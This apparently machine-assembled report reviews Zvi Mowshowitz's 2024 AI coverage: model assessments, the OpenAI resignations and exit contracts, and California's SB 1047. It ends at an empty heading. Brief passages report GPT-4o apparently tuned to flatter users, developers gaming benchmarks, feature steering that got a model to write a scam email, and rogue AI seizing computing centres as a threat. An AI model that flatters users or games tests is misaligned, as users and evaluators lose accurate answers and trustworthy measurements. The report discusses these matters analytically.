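# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI coverage, April to June 2024

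## What did Mowshowitz's weekly posts contain, and how did they judge the new models?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer, formerly a trader and game designer, who covers artificial intelligence full time in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Every Thursday he publishes a numbered survey of the week's AI news, and between surveys he writes long posts on single subjects, such as a new model, a podcast interview or a bill. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), his eleventh appearance on the AI podcast Cognitive Revolution, the producers credited him with five or more long posts a week and described him as the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle.

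Mowshowitz published thirteen surveys in the second quarter of 2024, one for each Thursday, from *AI #58* to *AI #70*. Between 18 April and 20 June, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic all announced new models or new ways of using them, and he assessed each announcement.

His posts assume readers know several terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify the model ("open weights"), while others keep them private and sell access ("closed" models). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOP in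 a training run measures how much computing power went into the model.

### One issue, from 9 May

*AI #63*, published on 9 May 2024, is typical of Mowshowitz's weekly posts. It has eighteen headings, including the introduction, and fourteen of them reappear seven weeks later in the last issue of the quarter. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects good uses of present AI ("mundane utility" is his phrase for everyday usefulness), and another section collects the failures. "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakery and spam, "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment, "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers policy, "Rhetorical Innovation" covers the state of the argument about AI risk, and the last section is for jokes.

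Under the first of these, he discussed a finding by the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan about agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the agents they tried did no better than a cheaper method, which was to ask GPT-4 again with a little more randomness whenever it failed. Mowshowitz accepted the result but questioned how often cost matters. It matters a good deal to a company running queries in bulk with no human watching. But when a programmer has to read, use and maintain the code, the programmer's time costs far more than the model, and Mowshowitz wrote that he would pay a hundred times more for better answers at the same speed.

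Much of the issue consists of posts from X and passages of journalism, quoted under their authors' names. Mowshowitz sometimes adds someone else's reply, then gives his own view. For example, he quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, predicting that today's systems will soon look "laughably bad", followed by the critic Colin Fraser, who takes this as an admission that GPT-4 is useless. Mowshowitz answers that GPT-4 can be laughable compared with its successors and still be highly useful now, as anyone's first computer was. He also quotes at length from Maggie Harrison Dupré's investigation of AdVon, a company that placed machine-written product reviews in newspapers and magazines under invented bylines. He adds that publishers who sell their good name this way will soon have none left. In the same passage he adopts "slop", then a new word for unwanted AI-generated content.

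The drawback is that the length of an item doesn't reflect its importance. Mowshowitz expected people to remember that week for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures and interactions of biological molecules. Its makers reported at least a 50% improvement over existing methods for some kinds of interaction. He gave it a few lines and some jokes, and gave AdVon several times as much space.

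Mowshowitz gave more space to arguments that interested him. Chinese researchers had proposed Sophon, a training method meant to prevent anyone from later fine-tuning a published model (training it further on new examples) to acquire a chosen skill. An image model might, for instance, remain unable to learn celebrity faces. Mowshowitz liked the idea for cases like that, where the developer knows exactly what to block, but he objected that it could undermine safety testing. If testers find that a model lacks dangerous abilities A, B and C, which are the easiest to acquire, they can reasonably infer that it also lacks the harder D, E and F. That inference fails if the developer has specifically blocked A, B and C, because their absence then reveals nothing about the rest. He also expected a sufficiently intelligent system to work out the missing knowledge for itself.

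Mowshowitz covered subjects that needed more room in separate posts. In *AI #63* he moved a list of 95 theses about AI to its own post and put off discussing OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company wants its models to behave. He was catching up by the end of June. *AI #70* covered a month-old summit in Seoul and a RAND report on the theft of model weights, and in it he pointed readers to separate posts on the Model Spec and on Anthropic's newest model.

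Mowshowitz uses a stricter layout for podcasts. Time-stamped items at the left margin summarise what the speakers said, and the indented items beneath them are his own comments unless he labels them otherwise. For example, his notes on Dwarkesh Patel's roughly four-and-a-half-hour interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, include the complaint that climate commitments keep American data centres from using natural gas. Mowshowitz replies that a data centre in the Gulf, presumably burning oil, would emit more. Readers can easily tell his views from the speakers', though he still chooses what to summarise.

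### Liking present AI, fearing what comes next

Mowshowitz likes current AI but fears what the leading companies are trying to build. In *AI #63* he quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the moral worth of creating abundance through technology. He fully agreed, adding only that people have to work to make sure the abundance reaches humans.

Mowshowitz explained the reasoning behind the fear most clearly in his reply to Michael Strain, an economist who had made the standard argument that technology creates new jobs to replace those it destroys. Mowshowitz agreed that this holds in the near term, since people move to task Y when a machine takes over task X. But he argued that a general enough machine will also do Y, and then the new task Z that the economy creates next. Strain had also answered worries about human extinction by listing the benefits of past progress, from lower child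 mortality to better drugs. Mowshowitz rewrote the passage with fossil fuels in place of AI. Most of the benefits still applied, but none of them affected whether burning the fuel warms the climate.

That is a fair objection to Strain's argument, but it does not show that machines will be able to do task Z. This is the real disagreement, since Strain expects AI to remain a tool. The employment evidence in the same issue could not settle this either. In a survey of Texas firms, nearly 40% used AI. Of those, 10% said AI had reduced their need for workers and 2% said it had increased that need.

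Given this outlook, he judges a new model separately on how useful it is and how much danger its release adds. He distrusts benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) as a measure of usefulness because developers can game them, so he waits for reports from people who have used the model. He can find a model very useful while thinking its release adds very little danger.

### Llama 3 and the Zuckerberg interview

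Meta published the weights of two Llama 3 models on 18 April, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Mark Zuckerberg discussed them the same day on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A version with more than 400 billion parameters was still in training. Mowshowitz thought the released models were strong for their size, but found the smaller one's scores "if anything suspiciously high". Meta had used the older Llama 2 to filter an enormous body of training text, and he worried more than usual that the text included test questions. He also noted that the models had a short context window and could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *AI #61* that the models impressed everyone except stock market investors.

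Mowshowitz enjoyed the interview with Zuckerberg, who struck him as having real views and being committed to open release, though not absolutely. But Zuckerberg never named a capability at which Meta would stop publishing weights, or a sign by which he would recognize that the danger had arrived. Mowshowitz thought this was because Zuckerberg did not expect such capabilities to exist. In his view, Zuckerberg thought of AI as a component of Meta's products and expected energy shortages to slow its growth.

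Mowshowitz considered the safety of Llama 3 in the hands of three groups of users. Meta itself would run the model behind its own filters, and responsible outside companies would do something similar. The third group would remove the safeguards or download a copy from someone who already had. He assumed Meta's only plan for this group was to hope the model could do little harm. He shared that hope for the two small models and called their release a normal business decision. He put the direct safety of releasing the 400-billion-parameter version between 99% and 99.9%, compared with a world in which nobody ever openly released a GPT-4-class model. Since other developers would probably release such a model anyway, he put the safety of Meta's own choice above 99.9%.

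The post's alarm is about later models, and about nobody being able to recall published weights. Mowshowitz compared the options to those in a pandemic: let it spread, suppress it early, or let it in and try to manage the consequences. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had proposed a version of the third, in which society secures its large computing centres so that rogue AI systems cannot seize them. Mowshowitz thought this strictly harder than preventing the release, because it needs the same controls plus many more, perhaps down to personal computers. His argument depends on how capable open models get. If they level off, there is little to suppress, and the controls would be a burden without a benefit. He conceded this when he said that sensible people on both sides were arguing about where to set the threshold. The same dispute returned in the fight over California's SB 1047.

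Meta released the 405B Llama model in July. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz called the new Llama models very good and probably the best open models of their sizes. He rejected the claim by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that they now performed as well as the best closed models, and ranked the largest below both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet.

### GPT-4o, Google I/O and Apple Intelligence

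In *AI #63*, Mowshowitz puzzled over an anonymous model called "gpt2-chatbot" on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote. Four days later OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and gpt2-chatbot turned out to be an early version of it. GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in a single network. Earlier voice assistants had first converted speech to text, which lost the tone of voice. GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. It cost developers half as much as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and ran twice as fast. Free ChatGPT users, who had been using GPT-3.5, got limited access to the new model.

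Mowshowitz considered GPT-4o's price, speed and free access the main news. He called it the kind of AI progress he could support, because it made existing intelligence easier to use without adding much more, and so carried very little catastrophic risk. The evidence on its quality was mixed, since its lead on the Arena was much larger than its gains on the automated benchmarks. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that Arena scores can understate a strong model, because many questions are too easy to separate the best answers. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that the score instead overstated GPT-4o, because OpenAI had tuned it to tell people what they wanted to hear. He settled on a rating of something like "4.25" on a scale where GPT-4 is 4.

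The personality he could not stand. The demonstrations were full of forced enthusiasm and compliments, and one in which GPT-4o tutored a student in mathematics struck him as a failure of teaching. The student seemed lost, and the model praised him for mumbling through, where a good tutor would have noticed and helped. Others saw the same video and announced the arrival of universal private tuition. (One of the voices also set off a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson.)

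Google held its I/O developer conference the next day. Nover (2024), in *Google and OpenAI's competition heats up*, summarized the announcements as a plan to put AI into all of Google's products. Mowshowitz wrote that Google had announced a new version of almost everything, but so confusingly that it was hard to tell what was real. He suspected that Google had matched most of what OpenAI showed, with wider distribution, but declined to name a winner until people could use both companies' products.

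Mowshowitz (2024) was similarly careful about Apple Intelligence, which he called the big news of the week in *AI #68*. Apple promised a Siri with access to everything on the phone. The device would handle most requests itself, Apple's own servers would take harder ones, and the hardest would go to OpenAI if the user agreed each time. He thought this would be pretty great if the AI proved good and safe enough, and a major advantage over Google if Apple delivered and Google did not. Two weeks later he relayed a complaint from Saagar Jha, who thought Apple's promises about its private servers made an ordinary security chip sound more impressive than it was.

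Apple did not deliver what it announced in 2024. Reacting to the company's next round of promises, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that anyone who had taken the 2024 announcements at face value had been badly burned. He described the new Siri as running on a model derived from Google's Gemini. Mowshowitz had qualified his judgment with an "if", so Apple's failure did not contradict it, but he gave no estimate of how likely Apple was to fail.

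### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Mowshowitz said without hedging that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, was the best model for most purposes and the one to use for conversation. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reached nearly the same view on the day of release. He reported that the model cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of Anthropic's older and larger Claude 3 Opus, and ran twice as fast.

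Anthropic reported that specialists preferred the new model to Opus in up to 82% of comparisons in law and 73% in finance. Mowshowitz estimated perhaps 60% for ordinary users asking ordinary questions. Colin Fraser objected that the model still failed puzzles a six-year-old could solve. Mowshowitz replied that people pick those puzzles because language models fail them. That is true, and it explains why the failures are easy to find, but not why a system with better reasoning should keep failing in the same places.

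On an internal Anthropic test of fixing and improving software, the model passed 64% of cases, against 38% for Opus, and an employee reported that it had changed some engineers' expectations of how soon far more powerful AI would arrive. The result also interested Mowshowitz because it raised the question of whether this counted as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer, mocked the idea, saying that people were getting work done with a good tool. Mowshowitz agreed that it was a good tool, but he saw a danger if the labour needed for each advance fell faster than the advances got harder, so that progress fed on itself. He did not think this had happened, but wrote that it would start with something like what the employee described.

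He welcomed the news that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested the model before release, but complained that Anthropic published less about its own safety testing than Google had for Gemini 1.5. He expected Anthropic's lead to be brief, since OpenAI was at the end of a product cycle and would probably retake the lead with GPT-5.

### Looking inside a model, and writing down how it should behave

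In May Anthropic's researchers had published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which tried to identify the concepts inside an earlier Claude model. Studying single artificial neurons explains little, because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers instead trained a second network to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" out of millions. Many features each matched one recognisable idea, in several languages and in pictures. The researchers then amplified features by hand, and when they set the one for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The public could talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude, for a day.

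Mowshowitz valued the method because it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. He also saw that anyone with access to the model's internals could use it to strengthen the traits that a safety team wants to weaken. For example, amplifying a feature for scam emails got the model to write one. The researchers acknowledged that they had found only a fraction of the model's features, so not finding a worrying feature is limited evidence that the model lacks one.

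OpenAI's Model Spec pursued the same aim by describing the intended behaviour in words. In the first draft, published in May 2024, OpenAI divided its guidance into broad objectives, firm rules, and defaults that developers or users could change. Mowshowitz responded six weeks later and thought the draft was a solid first attempt. He approved most of OpenAI's decision to publish it, because outsiders can then tell whether a bad answer reflects what the company wanted or a failure to achieve it. His main complaint was that he often couldn't tell which instructions were rules and which were defaults.

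### A forecast about open weights

That spring Mowshowitz also estimated about a 70% chance that open-weight models would fall increasingly behind closed ones, and he expected Meta not to release the largest Llama 4 model.

The prediction about Meta did well. In April 2025 the company published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but not those of Behemoth, a larger model it announced at the same time. The two released models used far less training compute than Grok 3, a closed model from the same spring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives figures of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, against 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. By 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Meta was keeping its frontier model Muse Spark 1.1 proprietary. None of this shows that Meta came to share Mowshowitz's fears, since a company may keep a model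 closed simply to make money from it.

The 70% forecast is harder to score because the result depends on how the lag is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a single index of published tests and measures how long after a closed model each leading open model matched it. By that measure open models have gained ground, with a lag of 3.4 months in mid-2026, compared with a record 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 on the private ones, and a gap that has grown since its low point in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed its closed equivalent by 2.2 months on the index, but a US government evaluation cited by FutureSearch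 put it 8 months behind.

Mowshowitz had argued in *AI #63* that public benchmarks were losing their value and that hidden tests were the way forward. On hidden tests, the trend since early 2025 favours him. But he forecast that open and closed models would steadily diverge, and the gap was instead smallest nine months after the forecast, then widened. A lag of some months also has not kept open models out of serious work. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that almost nobody did anything economically valuable with R1, whereas the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) came closer to the evidence by predicting that open models will not keep up in all areas, which leaves room for them to keep up in some.

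## What did Mowshowitz conclude from the resignations and exit contracts at OpenAI?

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said he was leaving. Jan Leike followed with a two-word announcement, "I resigned". They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. Within days the company dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

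Sutskever's position had been awkward since November 2023, when he and other directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman came back within days, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work.

Leike explained his resignation on 17 May. He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company was not preparing properly for its next few models, let alone for superintelligence. In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), posted on 20 May, Mowshowitz read this as a very polite way of saying that things were dire. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a long reply, but Mowshowitz found nothing new in it.

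They did write that they would accept release delays if a model had not met their safety bar. Sun Journal later reported that some safety staff had felt pressured that spring to rush their tests of GPT-4o for a May launch. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began.

### The missing computing power

When OpenAI created the team, it promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to that. OpenAI allocated the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

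According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted, wondered why people thought the pledge was large, because 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023 might be a small amount by 2027.

In a follow-up post on 28 May, Mowshowitz called the promise a lie because OpenAI either could have kept it or had known from the start that it could not. But only the second would have made it a lie in July 2023. OpenAI's leaders may have meant it then and dropped it once chips became scarce. That would still be a broken promise, and a serious one if, as the former team member Leopold Aschenbrenner said, the company had used it to recruit people. The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised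 billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

### What a resignation is evidence of

Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left in six months, and compared them with a Superalignment team of about 20. (Kahn put the team at about 25.) The comparison is rough because some of the seven worked elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI had fired two of the seven, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz also asked three chatbots to name the most important people in the history of OpenAI's safety work, and found that over 70% of them had left, though this result mostly reflects who was well known. The departures continued, and by August Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) put the losses at nearly half of the AGI safety staff.

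He called these departures a "costly signal", meaning an act that requires enough sacrifice that people rarely do it unless they mean it. Someone who leaves OpenAI gives up a well-paid job and any say in what may be the most important technology of the century. If many of the people who know most about OpenAI's safety work leave anyway, an outsider should think worse of the company. The signal is weaker when people give up less, though, and a leading AI researcher has other offers. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

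One critic, posting as Mason, thought the whole affair meant nothing, because people who really believed their employer was about to destroy humanity would break their contracts and say so, not post cryptic farewells. Mowshowitz agreed that the departing staff probably did not know of a specific and imminent catastrophe. But he worried that OpenAI would handle AGI badly at some unknown date, and in that case there is never an obvious day to ruin oneself by speaking out. He added that people who do ruin themselves get called idiots, so critics can dismiss departing staff whether or not they speak out.

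Other commentators offered less dramatic explanations. The entrepreneur Arthur Breitman guessed that priorities had shifted and that safety teams no longer got staff or chips. Colin Fraser thought OpenAI now wanted to sell access to ChatGPT and could not afford basic research into what he regarded as science fiction. Mowshowitz didn't believe OpenAI was short of money, given how easily it could raise more, and thought a culture clash or political fight fitted the facts better.

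A shift towards products fits Leike's account, since he was complaining about that shift. It is an alternative to the darker suspicion, which Mowshowitz also raised, that Altman was using the aftermath of November to clear out people who worried about extinction. Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing. Five said the shortage of computing power got worse after the failed firing, while one said it had troubled the team from the beginning. They also said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. The team may have gone short because it had lost his support and the company had a hugely popular product, without anyone wanting revenge.

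Mowshowitz allowed that the two most prominent resignations, taken alone, might have an innocent explanation, with Sutskever leaving for an exciting new project and taking Leike with him. Sutskever did announce a new company in June, Safe Superintelligence Inc., which planned to build only a safe superintelligence, but Leike had already gone to Anthropic.

### The exit contracts

On 17 May, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed why former employees had said so little about OpenAI. Mowshowitz relied on her reporting throughout, and it changed how he interpreted their silence.

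OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that was worth more than salary for many of them. Under their first-day paperwork, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units, including vested ones they had already earned. Lawyers normally use "general release" to mean a waiver of legal claims, and nobody Piper spoke to had given the requirement much thought.

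The document OpenAI gave them when they left went much further. It prohibited them from revealing that the agreement existed and from criticising the company for life, even based on public information. A former employee who told a friend that a published OpenAI paper was poor might be in breach. In at least one case OpenAI demanded a signature in seven days instead of 60 and discouraged the person from consulting a lawyer, though it gave way on the deadline when people pushed.

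Even signing did not free staff, because they could sell their units only in tender offers, which are sales the company organises, and OpenAI could exclude whomever it liked. When employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened to shut them out of these sales instead. Mowshowitz called this the ace in the hole, because cancelling someone's earned pay might fail in court and would expose the whole scheme, whereas excluding someone from a sale was easy.

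Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly with AGI, refused to sign the exit contract. The equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before him. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI little credit for never having taken anyone's vested equity, because the threat had worked and the company had not needed to carry it out.

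*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former staff compiled soon afterwards, put the number who might have signed at over 500. Some now held senior posts at the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Mowshowitz concluded that former employees' silence was no longer good evidence that they had nothing to complain about. He was right, although their silence is not evidence of wrongdoing either.

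It is also unclear how much of the silence the contracts caused. Beth Barnes, who signed one and later founded METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries* that the risk of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. In her experience, people kept quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the many informal ways a lab can make life harder for critics and their friends, and researchers' wish to look neutral. These pressures would remain without non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign secret non-disparagement clauses, though apparently without threatening equity they had earned.

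### What Altman knew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the provision should never have existed, that he had not known about it and should have, and that the company was already correcting its paperwork. Mowshowitz thanked him for the apology but did not believe that he had not known.

Piper then published the documents. They included incorporation papers, signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023 according to Business Insider, with the clauses that gave OpenAI power over vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the provision went back to 2019. According to a Vox passage quoted by Hasnain, Kwon had signed a letter that plainly required a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose the units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was still signing such agreements on 29 April 2024, about two months after OpenAI said it had noticed the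 problem.

In his post of 28 May, Mowshowitz treated these signatures as strong evidence that executives had known about the terms. He had asked around and heard that terms this harsh are rare and that lawyers do not add them unasked. Chief executives do sign things they have not read, and he had granted that they cannot keep track of every legal document. Others argued in Altman's defence that a clever man would never knowingly have signed something so certain to disgrace him, but Mowshowitz replied that he had largely stopped believing such arguments. The documents do not prove that Altman read the clause, but they make it hard to believe that nobody at the top knew what departing employees had to sign.

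In late May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units or enforce the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides. Mowshowitz had asked for more in *OpenAI: Exodus*, including a written guarantee that everyone could take part in future sales. He called the letters a large step in the right direction but pointed out that some recipients had been told only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. OpenAI also kept control of the tender offers.

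So few former employees announced their release that some people also suspected OpenAI had quietly withheld releases from its most dangerous critics. This came to look less likely, because in June Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely, and Kokotajlo got his equity back. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning that ban, so he had to write back and ask for permission to say he had been released.

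### The voice, the old board and a reader's question

Mowshowitz saw the same lack of candour in a dispute over Sky, one of GPT-4o's voices, which many listeners thought sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to provide a voice in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had asked again just before the launch. Altman had posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI. OpenAI said it had hired another actress and that any resemblance was a coincidence.

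The Washington Post then reported evidence that OpenAI had not told the actress to imitate anyone. Mowshowitz accepted this but thought it settled little, since a company that auditions 400 people can find a natural match without asking for an impression. His argument explains how OpenAI could have got a similar voice on purpose, but does not prove that it did.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, defended their decision in The Economist that month. Toner was more specific on a podcast, where she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Mowshowitz was on their side but found the article frustratingly vague. He also thought it inconsistent to stand by the firing after agreeing to let Altman return, and suggested the new board would have good grounds to fire him again.

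By now Mowshowitz sounded so hostile to Altman that a reader asked what had gone wrong with his earlier judgment. Two months before, he had written that he liked Altman and that Altman "strives for what he believes is good". Another reader pointed out that the next lines described a man whose greatest talents were political manoeuvring and deception, and whose word nobody could trust. The first reader agreed, but said that older posts had been warmer. Mowshowitz therefore already considered Altman untrustworthy before May, but he seems to have stopped believing that Altman's good intentions made up for it.

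### Aschenbrenner's firing and the right to warn

In June, Aschenbrenner gave his side of his dismissal on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, and after a serious security incident he sent it to the board. The company reprimanded him for this. It later searched his communications and fired him. The official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, though he said he had removed everything confidential from it. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

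In *OpenAI #8* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that if the story of Aschenbrenner's firing was true and complete, OpenAI had punished a whistleblower and was treating its own board as an enemy. He noted twice that he had seen no denial. The lack of a denial was weak evidence, because employers often refuse to discuss dismissals. In July, OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his firing.

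The board had meanwhile set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its members, to review the company's safeguards. In June it added Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. Mowshowitz left the appointment for a later post because he considered it a largely separate subject. Nakasone's experience was relevant to Aschenbrenner's complaint about spies, but less relevant to the concern of Carroll Wainwright, who had just left OpenAI because he doubted that the nonprofit's board could control the business it oversaw.

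On 4 June Wainwright, Kokotajlo and eleven others published an open letter, known as "Right to Warn". All but two had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their equity
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body
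- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Mowshowitz thought nobody should object to the first three. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the fourth "obviously crazy". He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, and that product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, explained that the clause was meant for cases where a company breaks a voluntary safety promise, because the public cannot tell and an employee who notices can report it only to the company.

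Mowshowitz partly agreed with Achiam. He thought Achiam exaggerated, but also that the fourth commitment would do more harm than good and that no company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred to leave the rule in place and rely on people to break it when the danger was great enough and accept the consequences, though he thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist them. His own evidence about the contracts weakens this position, since hundreds of people had probably faced a smaller test of the same kind and Kokotajlo was the first known to pass it.

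He had more hope for the law, and cited the contracts as a reason for the whistleblower protections in California's SB 1047. A later California law, SB 53 of 2025, protects employees who assess catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. That covers part of the second request. On the fourth request, the law's position is close to what Mowshowitz wanted.

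### Evidence under oath

Much of what Mowshowitz believed about Altman in 2024 rested on anonymous sources. Named people later supported some of it in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, described a declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

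In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman's honesty, which drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of the memos as a record of "alleged deceptions and manipulations". Mowshowitz gave his verdict as "No trust" in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

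The case went to trial that spring. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Most specifically, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which she believed was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley described a similar false assurance about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer cited eight people, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others, according to The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*.

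Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Achiam, the critic of the open letter, said that Altman had been honest with him in all his direct experience, as Devdiscourse's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reported. Several witnesses against Altman had reasons to dislike him. Sutskever and Murati now ran rival companies, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when he returned. But they had held very different jobs at OpenAI and made very similar complaints.

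On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the court never ruled on the merits, as Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk said he would appeal.

The later evidence mostly supports Mowshowitz on Altman's honesty, but it gives less support to the idea of a deliberate purge. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes testimony from Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left after it dissolved her safety team. She said that people there used to talk about AGI and safety all the time, and that it gradually became "more like a product-focused organization". Under cross-examination, she accepted that the work probably needed a great deal of money, and she thought Musk's own AI company was likely worse on safety.

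## Why did Mowshowitz defend California's SB 1047?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that train the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Few people paid attention to it until the end of April 2024, when objections spread across Twitter and Substack within days, as Mowshowitz recounted in Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

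Mowshowitz had already gone through the bill in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. On 2 May he reread it and answered every objection he could find. He concluded that many critics were attacking provisions it did not contain. The bill itself affected only a few very rich companies, and mostly required precautions he thought they should be taking anyway.

### The bill as it stood in May

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered a model trained with less if developers could expect it to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model would have in 2024. Mowshowitz thought this probably included no model then available, though the largest Llama 3 might qualify once Meta finished it. He set out a developer's duties as a flow chart:

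1. A developer whose model fell below both thresholds had no duties.
2. A developer who modified someone else's model (a "derivative" model) had none either, because the original developer stayed responsible.
3. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model that would be no more capable than an existing exempt or non-covered one. The developer certified this under penalty of perjury. If the claim proved wrong in good faith, the developer had 30 days to report it and had to stop operating the model until it met the other requirements.
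4. Any other developer of a covered model had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down during training, follow official guidance and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe tests for hazardous capabilities and say what would trigger a shutdown.
5. After training, a developer whose tests found no hazardous capabilities could claim the exemption. Without it, the developer could release the model only with reasonable safeguards against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of modified versions. Yearly reviews followed, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

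SB 1047 defined "hazardous capability" narrowly. A model had one if it could help cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also qualified if it could help cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or through autonomous conduct by an AI that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition also included other threats of comparable severity.

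Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue, penalties would be proportional to the model's training cost, and good faith would be a complete defence. A new Frontier Model Division would issue guidance and process certifications, but developers would not need its approval before releasing a model.

### Start-ups, academics and prison

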